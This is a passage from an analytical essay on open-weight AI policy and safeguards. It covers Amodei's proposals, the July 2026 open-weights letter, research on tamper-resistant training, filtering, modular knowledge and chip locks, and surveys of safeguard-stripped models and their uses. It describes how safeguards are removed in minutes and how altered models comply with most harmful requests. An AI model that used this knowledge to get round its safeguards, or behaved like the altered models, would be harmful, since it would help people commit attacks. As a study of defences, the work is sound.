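Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants much narrower restrictions. On 27 July 2026 he published a post rejecting the accusation that his company wanted to ban open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Such a ban would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists, since it would rarely apply to them.

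Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Keeping weights closed would not prevent this, since the most dangerous model might be one China trained in secret and gave only to its army and secret police. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious faults. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of these risks than closed ones.

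He asked for three measures. First, the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling, because China can make only a limited number of chips itself. Second, it should act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it helps companies with few chips get within a few months of the leaders. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt.

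These measures are easier to defend than a ban because they would leave most people's access to AI unchanged. They still need enforcement, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Testing an open-weight model would be most useful if it included versions with the safeguards removed, since some people will use the model that way.

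Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that some critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The company would gain if strict tests kept free competitors off the market, but that doesn't make the tests a bad idea.

### Active shields

The policy of wide access began with Drexler. He expected that somebody would eventually release a dangerous replicator, by accident or on purpose, and in *Engines of Creation* he proposed "active shields" as a defence. The shields against replicators would be tiny machines spread through the environment, which would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. People would then not have to rely on every other builder's honesty. But the shields would have to be ready before anyone released a dangerous replicator,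 so Drexler and More both wanted responsible countries to stay ahead.

Joy compared the idea with the 1980s plan to shield the United States from Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but considered a shield for the whole country nonsense. A few per cent of a nuclear attack is still many bombs, and a single surviving replicator might be enough to start the copying again.

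He also feared that a shield might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as in an autoimmune disease. Joy's claim that nothing could prevent this seems too strong, because Drexler's shields were to have built-in constraints that limited their use as weapons, and designers could presumably make them depend on outside supplies or instructions. But a shield would have to work outdoors all over the world for many years, where it would be much harder to keep safe than in a factory tank. Anyone who defeated its constraints would also have a weapon that was already everywhere. Active shields would therefore need very good built-in safeguards themselves, which makes them less of an alternative to such safeguards than they first appear.

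### The brakes society already has

Joy wrote that technology was carrying people into the new century with no brakes. Brown and Duguid replied that he had overlooked existing defences because he was looking only at the technology, and not at the courts, regulators, customers and protesters around it.

Predictions that ignore such people often go wrong. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer forecast that uranium would soon heat homes and power cars, and called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". Genetically modified food looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters and regulators intervened and customers refused to buy it. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and spent hundreds of millions dealing with the crops that StarLink contaminated.

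They also argued that a replicator needs a suitable environment to spread, and that people are good at making environments unsuitable, as they have done for many diseases with sewers, hand washing and quarantine. Networks also help. The internet spreads computer viruses quickly, but it also spreads the remedies and lets victims find one another and trace the source. Biologists in rival laboratories similarly watch one another.

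This is a useful correction to Joy, and the best general reason to think that a world with many imperfect safeguards could cope. But the examples mostly concern companies that wanted customers or diseases that gave people time to respond. A boycott does not work on someone with nothing to sell, and even a remedy that spreads as fast as the virus comes too late for the first victims. Brown and Duguid accepted that people might do a lot of damage with the new technologies, but thought that this was still very far from destroying society.

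Their confidence about AI now looks misplaced. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and they thought robots and software agents would remain too limited to threaten humanity.

### The open letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, is the most prominent recent case for wide access. Axios traces it to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and to fears that the US government would respond with restrictions. CNA, a news broadcaster, counted about two dozen signatories besides Nvidia at the launch, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, and by 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon,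 SpaceX and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommended. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open-weight models, and CNA notes that the heads of Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir had argued that such models would help customers control their costs. Commercial interest is therefore no more a reason to dismiss Amodei's argument than to dismiss theirs.

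The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as the developer's loss of control after release. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond to new threats. For example, closed models had refused to help Hugging Face after the break-in. Amodei replied that broad access might just as easily help attackers more than defenders, and that he was especially worried about biology.

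The letter also compares AI with open-source software, which is often secure because many people can inspect it and fix its flaws. The signatories expect outside researchers to improve the safeguards on open-weight models in the same way. Researchers probably will develop better safeguards, but the users who most need to be stopped are less likely to install them. People install security updates to protect themselves, whereas a better safeguard on an AI model often protects other people from the user, so the users it is meant to stop have good reason to keep the old version.

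The signatories' other main argument is that closed models are not inherently safe either. Outsiders may not be able to tell when one fails, and thieves may break into the company that runs it. If everyone depends on a few such companies, one fault or bad decision at any of them can affect all its users at once. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought the fear of government restrictions was reasonable after the order that shut down Fable 5. That order would not have interrupted a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers.

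Supporters of restriction can reply that a few companies are easier to guard than millions of copies. Having many independent models is safer if the worst likely failure is a service that stops working. But if it is a model that helps someone start a pandemic, a single bad copy may be enough, and having many copies makes a bad one more likely.

The two sides partly overlap. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and OpenAI had just signed the letter in favour of open weights. Wanting people to have today's models is compatible with preparing to slow down the development of stronger ones.

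### Four questions of fact

Supporters of built-in safeguards, restricted access and wide access disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy or progress to give up for safety. But much of their disagreement is about four questions of fact.

If safeguards could be made too hard to remove, even for someone who owns the whole system, developers could release powerful models to everyone without releasing the dangerous abilities, and there would be much less need to restrict access. Joy and Amodei both doubt that safeguards are that reliable today, though Amodei mentions promising research on open-weight models.

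Supporters of built-in safeguards can tolerate some people leaving them out or removing them if most of the powerful systems keep their safeguards. For Joy and Bostrom, even a very small number of such cases could be too many.

Writers disagree about whether defenders can cope with systems that have no safeguards. Brown and Duguid, More, and the signatories of the July letter are fairly optimistic, at least if defenders have technology as good as the attackers'. Joy thought that defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the weapons, and Amodei expects the answer to depend on the kind of attack.

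Every form of restriction depends on whether governments, or anyone else, can make developers and users keep their safeguards. Built-in safeguards also depend on this wherever a competitor could gain by omitting them. More and Reynolds thought that the people who most needed restraining would be the least likely to obey.

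## Can a safeguard be made hard to remove?

A determined person who fully possesses an AI model can remove any safeguard developed so far. Researchers therefore try to increase tamper resistance, the effort that removal takes. How much that helps depends on what other ways the person has to get what they want.

### The cheapest of three costs

Somebody who wants a dangerous system without safeguards can remove them from an existing system, build an equivalent system without them, or obtain another one that is unguarded or easier to alter. Making a safeguard harder to remove deters them only until one of the other options is easier. Similarly, a good bicycle lock protects its owner's bicycle but doesn't reduce the number of thefts in a town if the thief can take a bicycle with a worse lock instead.

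Here is an example with invented figures. A developer releases an open-weight model that could help someone make a weapon. Removing its safeguards costs $1,000, while building an equivalent model would cost $20 million. A rival has released a model that is about as capable, with safeguards that cost $3,000 to remove. The developer then invents a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove.

| Situation | Remove the safeguard | Build an equivalent | Obtain another model | Cheapest route |
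|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | $1,000 | $20 million | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Better safeguard on the developer's model only | $100,000 | $20 million | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Better safeguard on both models | $100,000 | $20 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Somebody publishes an altered copy | $100,000 | $20 million | $0 | $0 |

If only one of the two developers adopts the better safeguard, removing it costs a hundred times as much as before, but the cheapest route to a dangerous model costs only three times as much. If both adopt it, the cheapest route also costs a hundred times as much. But once one person pays the $100,000 to remove the safeguard and publishes the resulting model, everyone else can get it for free.

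The size of the best models gives some protection against this. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the immediate risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But the safeguard has to deter every such group that might publish an altered copy.

The cost of building an equivalent model also changes. If it fell by two-thirds every year, the $20 million model would cost about $82,000 after five years, and building one without the safeguard would be cheaper than spending $100,000 to remove it. Distillation lowers the cost of building, and the chip controls that Amodei wants would raise it for the countries they apply to.

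Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set a similar limit on what a safeguard should have to withstand. They assumed that an opponent would not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost on removing it, because the opponent could then train a model without safeguards instead. Even this limit would be a very high standard for a leading model, and no existing safeguard comes close to meeting it.

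Even someone who can afford to remove a safeguard may lack the skill or the data, or may fear getting caught. If they turn to another model instead, it may be less capable, as it was for the bird flu researcher who had to use weaker versions of Claude. A safeguard that is hard to remove is therefore most useful on a model that is much more capable than any other model people can get.

### Training against simulated tampering

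Most safeguards in open-weight models work by blocking, and developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that people can undo current safeguards in minutes. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to switch off, but the institute still thinks they are worth releasing because they prevent accidents, stop unskilled users and give other developers something to build into their products.

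Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a safeguard harder to remove by training the model against simulated tampering. They started with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled its knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then briefly retrained a copy to recover that knowledge, as an attacker might, and measured how much it recovered. Finally, they adjusted the original model's weights so that a similar attack would recover less. For dangerous knowledge, they repeated this process 750 times.

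In simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × average of T(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated opponent has altered them. T is high if the altered model has become dangerous again and low if it is still safe. The researchers average T over a range of simulated opponents so that the model learns to resist more than one.

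R is high if the training has damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Without R, the easiest way to satisfy the first term would be to wreck the model, since a model full of random numbers can't help anyone make a weapon. R has two parts:

R(θ) = error in predicting harmless text + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

The first part increases if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text. In the second part, h stands for the signals inside the model as it reads that text, and θ₀ stands for the weights just before the practice began. The squared difference increases if the model starts to process harmless text differently. The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers set a at 3 or 4 and b at 1.

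The choice of T made a large difference. An earlier approach tried to make the opponent's errors as large as possible. Models trained this way made enormous errors at the start of the simulated retraining, but the opponent soon recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subject after tampering, which eventually held back the simulated opponent for the whole attempt.

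The researchers tested the method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The questions covered expert knowledge related to weapons but did not ask for weapons instructions. The researchers tampered with each model in up to 26 ways and averaged the results.

| Subject | Score with no safeguard | Best of four other methods, after tampering | New method, after tampering | General knowledge before and after adding the new safeguard |
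|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After tampering, the other methods had lost most of their effect, while the new one kept the model's performance fairly close to random guessing. But it also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer who accepted that loss would have trouble competing with one who didn't, so making a safeguard hard to remove could give developers more reason to leave it out.

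The method was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3. It seems easier to suppress a model's knowledge of virology than to preserve its refusals, perhaps because restoring that knowledge means recovering many facts, while removing refusals means changing only one behavior.

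Defences of this kind have also failed against methods they were not built for. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a broad class of defences that work by slowing retraining cannot stop an opponent who knows enough, although they may still prevent accidents.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to simulated attempts that are too short. Its method, PATCHER, trains the model against longer ones and reuses the result of each attempt for several rounds of training to reduce the computation needed. After tampering, a PATCHER model with 1.5 billion weights gave harmful answers to between 16% and 71% of requests, depending on the test. The range was 25% to 76% for a model with ordinary safety training, and 72% to 97% for one trained with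 Tamirisa and colleagues' method.

The method that had looked best in 2024 did worse in these tests than ordinary training. The testers may not have set it up as well as its inventors would have, and they used a different and much smaller model. But people who release a model need a safeguard that works without its inventors adjusting it. PATCHER's results also come from its inventors.

### TamperBench

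Developers usually test their own defences, and outsiders tend to get worse results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

TamperBench is a standard set of tests meant to make such comparisons fairer. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 open-weight models, most of them with 8 billion weights or fewer. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had given added defences. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a well-meaning user who adapts a model with harmless data, and seven imitated someone who wants to remove the safeguards. For each combination of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and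 kept the most harmful result.

They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and counted a result only if tampering had lowered that score by no more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may agree to everything without being able to help. Without that limit, the most harmful version of one model scored only 18% on the general test, down from 59%.

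The safeguards failed in all 21 models, and each model's worst result was above 0.74. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Early tests on larger models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave worst results of 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

Tamirisa and colleagues' method did best against deliberate tampering, lowering the worst result from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% without the defence. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved general ability and reduced the average harm caused by well-meaning changes from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate tampering.

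Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven published defences to three models, which gave them 21 more models to test. Tamirisa and colleagues' method lowered the average harm from deliberate tampering on one of the three models, from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences ruined the Llama models' general abilities without making them safe.

The defences did better against a much weaker form of tampering. Tuning a defence called Booster specifically against this form lowered one model's harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. This suggests such defences can help against careless users or opponents who give up quickly. Against full-strength tampering, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82.

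In the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, warns that a capable model without safeguards could do harm on a scale that no one person could manage by hand. TamperBench supports the concern that safeguards can be removed, at least for refusals. It doesn't measure how much harm the tested models, most of them small, could do. The researchers also didn't test the more promising approach, which is to build models that never learn the dangerous material.

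### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject would be harder to make dangerous. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that seemed harmless.

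The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models knew much less than an unfiltered model about the biology that the researchers used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and did about as well on other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The UK AI Security Institute repeats the tenfold figure, but some of its staff took part in the research, so this isn't independent confirmation.

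In this experiment, filtering also prevented erosion. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly ruined the safeguards added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

A tenfold improvement on a weak safeguard may still not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to do 100 could probably do thousands more. Their own attempts took about 17 hours each on two high-end chips. They think the main obstacle may be getting suitable data. The team that made the documents and questions for these tests spent more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to find or write, though nobody yet knows how much of it an opponent would need.

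Filtering brings the cost of removing the safeguard closer to the cost of building a model from scratch, because the opponent has to supply the missing knowledge as well as unlock the model. But they still get the rest, such as the model's language and general science, which the developer has already paid for.

A filtered model can also regain the knowledge without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models passages that contained the answers. The filtered models did well, as they might if someone connected them to a search engine. Circuit breaking, another defence, disrupts the way a model processes a dangerous subject, and it made models much worse at using the passages. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but didn't withstand everything the researchers tried.

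This limitation is less serious when the documents are easy to find, because a person could read them without the model's help. It is more serious when the documents are hard to understand and the model can explain them or work out how they fit together. A more capable model would presumably do this better, so filtering may protect less as models improve.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly help, and it often improved the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

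Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow topics or habits such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that detailed knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obliging. Cybersecurity is a particularly awkward case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

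Most data filters remove whole documents, which discards harmless text and may miss a dangerous sentence when the rest of the page is fine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

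Training that model to a given level in medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing power with token filtering as with unfiltered data, and about 30 times as much with document filtering. Both figures grew as the models got larger, which is encouraging because the models that people worry about are far larger than these.

The 7,000-fold figure applies only to someone who keeps training on the filtered data, whereas an opponent trying to restore the knowledge would use medical text. Rathi and Radford tested that case separately and found token filtering ten times as robust as a leading method of making a trained model forget, which is a useful gain but much smaller than 7,000-fold.

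They also found that a model that knew little medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions, and learned this better than an unfiltered model did. Developers can therefore use filtering and refusals together, and a person who removed the refusals would still have a model that was bad at medicine.

### Knowledge in removable modules

With filtering, a developer must decide before training what the model should never know. A company that wanted one model for the public, another for virologists and a third for security researchers would have to train three. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) shows how to get all three from a single training run. The research was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, and Amodei called it promising in the post for Anthropic.

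A method called GRAM gives the model a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses the core and the virology module together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. On ordinary text, training adjusts the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

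After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 combinations of knowledge. In the main experiment, filtering needed five separate runs to produce five versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. They compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject meant that the model did only as well as the ordinary one had after 60% of its training. GRAM scored about the same as filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on the ones it removed. A simpler method, which trains a core first and adds small adapters for each subject later, did about as well.

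GRAM's clearest advantage came when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. The researchers suggest that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. No company can label trillions of tokens perfectly, so coping with missing labels could matter more in practice than the cost saving.

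A score of 0.60 seems high for a model that is supposed to be ignorant of a subject. It is that high partly because small models spend most of their training learning how language works in general, which helps with virology papers as much as with anything else. The gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the researchers increased model size from 50 million weights to 5 billion. They have not tested GRAM on a leading model, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would weaken the separation.

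Roland and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, not whether anyone could do something dangerous with them. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, but they used only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues had used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped opponent would recover some of the knowledge with either method.

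For an open-weight model, the developer would delete the dangerous modules before publishing the rest, because anyone with the weights could switch disabled modules back on. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models already divided into specialised parts, by moving hazardous knowledge into parts the developer can remove.

### Locks in the chips

Deleting a module denies its knowledge to everyone, including the virologists. To give some people the full model and still keep some control over it, a developer would need a safeguard by dependence that worked outside the developer's own facilities. Such proposals usually put a lock in the chips that run the model.

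One safeguard would encrypt the model's weights so that only approved chips could read them. Customers could run the model on their own premises but couldn't see the weights, alter them or move them to another machine. With another safeguard, each chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence, a coded message that only the issuing authority could produce. The authority could refuse to renew the licence of anyone who misused the chips, even someone in another country.

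A chip that needs a licence to run resembles Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which the constructors stop when the broadcast stops. But a constructor stops because it stores no instructions of its own, whereas a chip without a licence could physically keep running, and only the lock prevents it. The chip depends on the licensing authority only for as long as the lock holds, so the safeguard is partly a form of blocking. People have defeated the locks on many games consoles, although the manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to make them secure.

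Encrypted weights are more like the broadcast, because without the key they are as useless as a constructor that receives nothing. Both have the weakness that information is easy to copy. Someone who obtained one readable copy of the weights could run it on any suitable chip without needing the key again, and someone who recorded a complete broadcast could play it to other constructors.

The vitamin architecture suggests a stronger form of dependence, because a vitamin part is a physical object that nobody can download and the replicator can't make. Advanced chips have the same advantage, since they are extremely hard to manufacture and the largest models need many of them. If all such chips had good locks, an opponent would have to break the locks on many chips or find another supply, and building a chip factory would be harder still.

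Powerful chips that people already own would still work without a licence, so for some years the cheapest way around a locked chip might be to buy an old one. Small models can run on ordinary computers, which a scheme for advanced chips wouldn't cover. A manufacturer that added locks voluntarily might also lose customers to one that didn't, so the law would probably have to require them.

A chip would also be poor at detecting what its owner was using it for. It could count calculations or check a licence fairly easily, but the calculations for designing a vaccine may look just like those for designing a weapon. Locked chips are therefore better suited to controlling who can train or run very large models than to preventing a particular misuse.

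They would also take away much of what people like about open-weight models, because even people who ran a model on their own computers would again need somebody else's permission.

In a milder kind of dependence, the company would withhold only the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the training data of a closed model and keep the sensitive material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. The filtered model could still use documents it had never seen, which is a weakness in an open-weight release but would be an advantage here. Roland and colleagues' modules could do the same job if the company switched them on only for approved customers. If someone stole the weights, though, they would probably get the modules too, because the modules are part of the weights, while the company could store the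 database somewhere else.

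## How often are safeguards left out or removed?

More than a thousand accounts on a single website have already published AI models with the safeguards removed. How much this matters depends on how many of these models there are, how capable they are and what people do with them. Most owners might leave safeguards alone, even if a determined owner can remove any of them.

### Counting altered models

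Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. According to WXXI News, the site listed about 600 models in 2024 whose uploaders had used one popular method to stop the models from refusing requests, and more than 6,000 by May 2026. In October CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for the method's name.

A search like this counts pages on a website, and many of the pages hold copies of the same model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most careful attempt to sort these pages. It searched Hugging Face for dozens of terms in several languages and used an AI model to classify the results, which dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

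| Type of search result | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Altered models merged with other models | 547 |
| Collections of harmful training data | 178 |
| False hits | 5,367 |

Only about one result in five was a newly altered model. If the 8,000 models CBS News found had the same ratio of copies to originals, about 2,400 would be originals.

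Whether to count the copies depends on the question. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models in general, leaves out repackaged versions and models with five or fewer downloads, which is sensible for estimating how often somebody has altered a model. But people mostly repackage models to make them small enough for a home computer, so the copies are often the versions that ordinary users can run. They also remain available if the original disappears.

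Another difficulty is that uploaders choose their own labels. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 models by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that people had adapted for interactive fiction without changing the safeguards. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19%. The labels are therefore informative, although some models with their safeguards supposedly removed still refuse a fair number of requests.

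Other uploaders don't label their models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these models by tracing which models were made from which. They suspected a model with an innocent name if it was made from an altered model or trained on harmful data. They found 11,598 models without safeguards this way. They tested 84 of these at random, and all lacked safeguards.

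Their total is higher partly because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular one, with more than 19 million downloads, was an early model that the French company Mistral released without any moderation. It should be included in a count of the unguarded models people can get, but not in a count of how often people remove safeguards.

None of these researchers could count models that people altered but never published, and a person planning a crime has good reason not to publish.

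### Downloads and users

The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times' reprint of the investigation, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, includes no independent check of either number. Both are at least plausible, since Sokhansanj added up 43 million downloads for the 8,608 models in the 2025 survey, even though download figures were missing for about a tenth of them.

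Altered models had 43 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million for one ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made up less than half a per cent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

Download counts also don't measure the number of users. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for every new machine, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's figures include automatic requests from scripts and applications. Thirteen million downloads could come from a million people who tried 13 models each, or from far fewer people whose automated systems download models repeatedly.

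Download counts can also understate how much these models are used. A model downloaded once can serve thousands of visitors to a website, and Hugging Face doesn't record copies that people get elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the unguarded models they identified had spread to other hosting platforms.

The download figures are more reliable as evidence of who supplies altered models. The five busiest accounts in Sokhansanj's survey provided 61% of the downloads, and the top 20 provided 86%. 10a Labs found that most people who alter models do it only once. A few prolific uploaders repackage the results for everybody else. This supports the earlier argument that a few skilled people can supply a very large number of unskilled ones.

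Most altered models are small. In 10a Labs' survey, the most common had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. Leading open-weight models are far larger and more capable, so one altered version of the best model available may be more worrying than thousands of altered small models. Peter Garraghan, the founder of an AI security company, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version. He may be exaggerating slightly, but one uploader in 10a Labs' survey altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

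### Ten minutes on an ordinary computer

Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing AI safeguards once required a senior employee at a leading AI company, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

In a May 2026 test, the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's open-weight models, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The toolmaker said he had done the same to a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch.

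Safeguards are being removed more often because removal has become easier. 10a Labs counted about 89 new altered models a month before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since roughly 45% of the later models, or about 150 a month, had no recorded connection with it. The supply of open-weight models was also growing, especially from China.

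Removing safeguards therefore no longer takes much skill, at least for models that fit on an ordinary computer. How much people gain from removing them depends on how well the safeguards worked.

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the results of a pilot benchmark of 27 AI models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. They asked each question only once and did not use jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

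The models fully refused 57% of the requests. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. Two of the 27 models were altered versions, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot tested only two altered models, too few to give a reliable average, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation listed. But its results agree fairly well with Sokhansanj's. In both tests, the altered models did nearly everything the testers asked, while the ordinary ones refused often but not reliably. Removing safeguards makes the most difference to a model that had good ones. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, and some other models gave so much help that a malicious user would have had little reason to alter them.

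### Why people use altered models

Nobody can monitor most uses of an altered model, so what is known comes mainly from things people have said or published.

Some of the reasons for removing safeguards are legitimate. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher told WXXI News that police might use an altered model to simulate an attack. Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in shows why security staff want models that will discuss attacks, although an ordinary open-weight model was enough there.

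Other people dislike the refusals themselves. The maker of the removal tool complained to WXXI News that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. A person can hold this view without wanting to ask a model anything dangerous.

Many users want pornography or erotic fiction, and some want to commit crimes. WXXI News describes a member of a cybercrime forum who asked how to get a model to help with scam calls, and another member who recommended the removal tool. In a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. These are anecdotes, and the person in the chat room may have been boasting.

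The closest thing to a measurement is 10a Labs' survey of 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. All of them used or recommended an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classified 25% of the programs as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning people could use them for good or ill.

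The one-quarter figure is a share of published programs, so it does not show that a quarter of the people who use altered models are malicious. One program might have ten thousand users or none, and a careful criminal would keep the code private. In addition, an AI model classified the programs, and no human checked its accuracy. The malicious category was also broad, covering content that exploits the lack of safeguards as well as fraud and hacking.

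Lin and colleagues searched where criminals were more likely to be. They found 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards, and 32 listings for such models on three underground forums. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. These findings show that criminals use the models, but not what share of the users are criminals.

The objection to built-in safeguards depends more on the number of malicious users than on their share. Suppose a million people use altered models. If 1% are malicious, that is 10,000 people, and if 0.01% are, it is still 100. The lower share would be a strong argument against treating the other 999,900 as suspects, but it would be much less reassuring if one of the 100 had a model that could help start a pandemic.

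### Safeguards lost by accident

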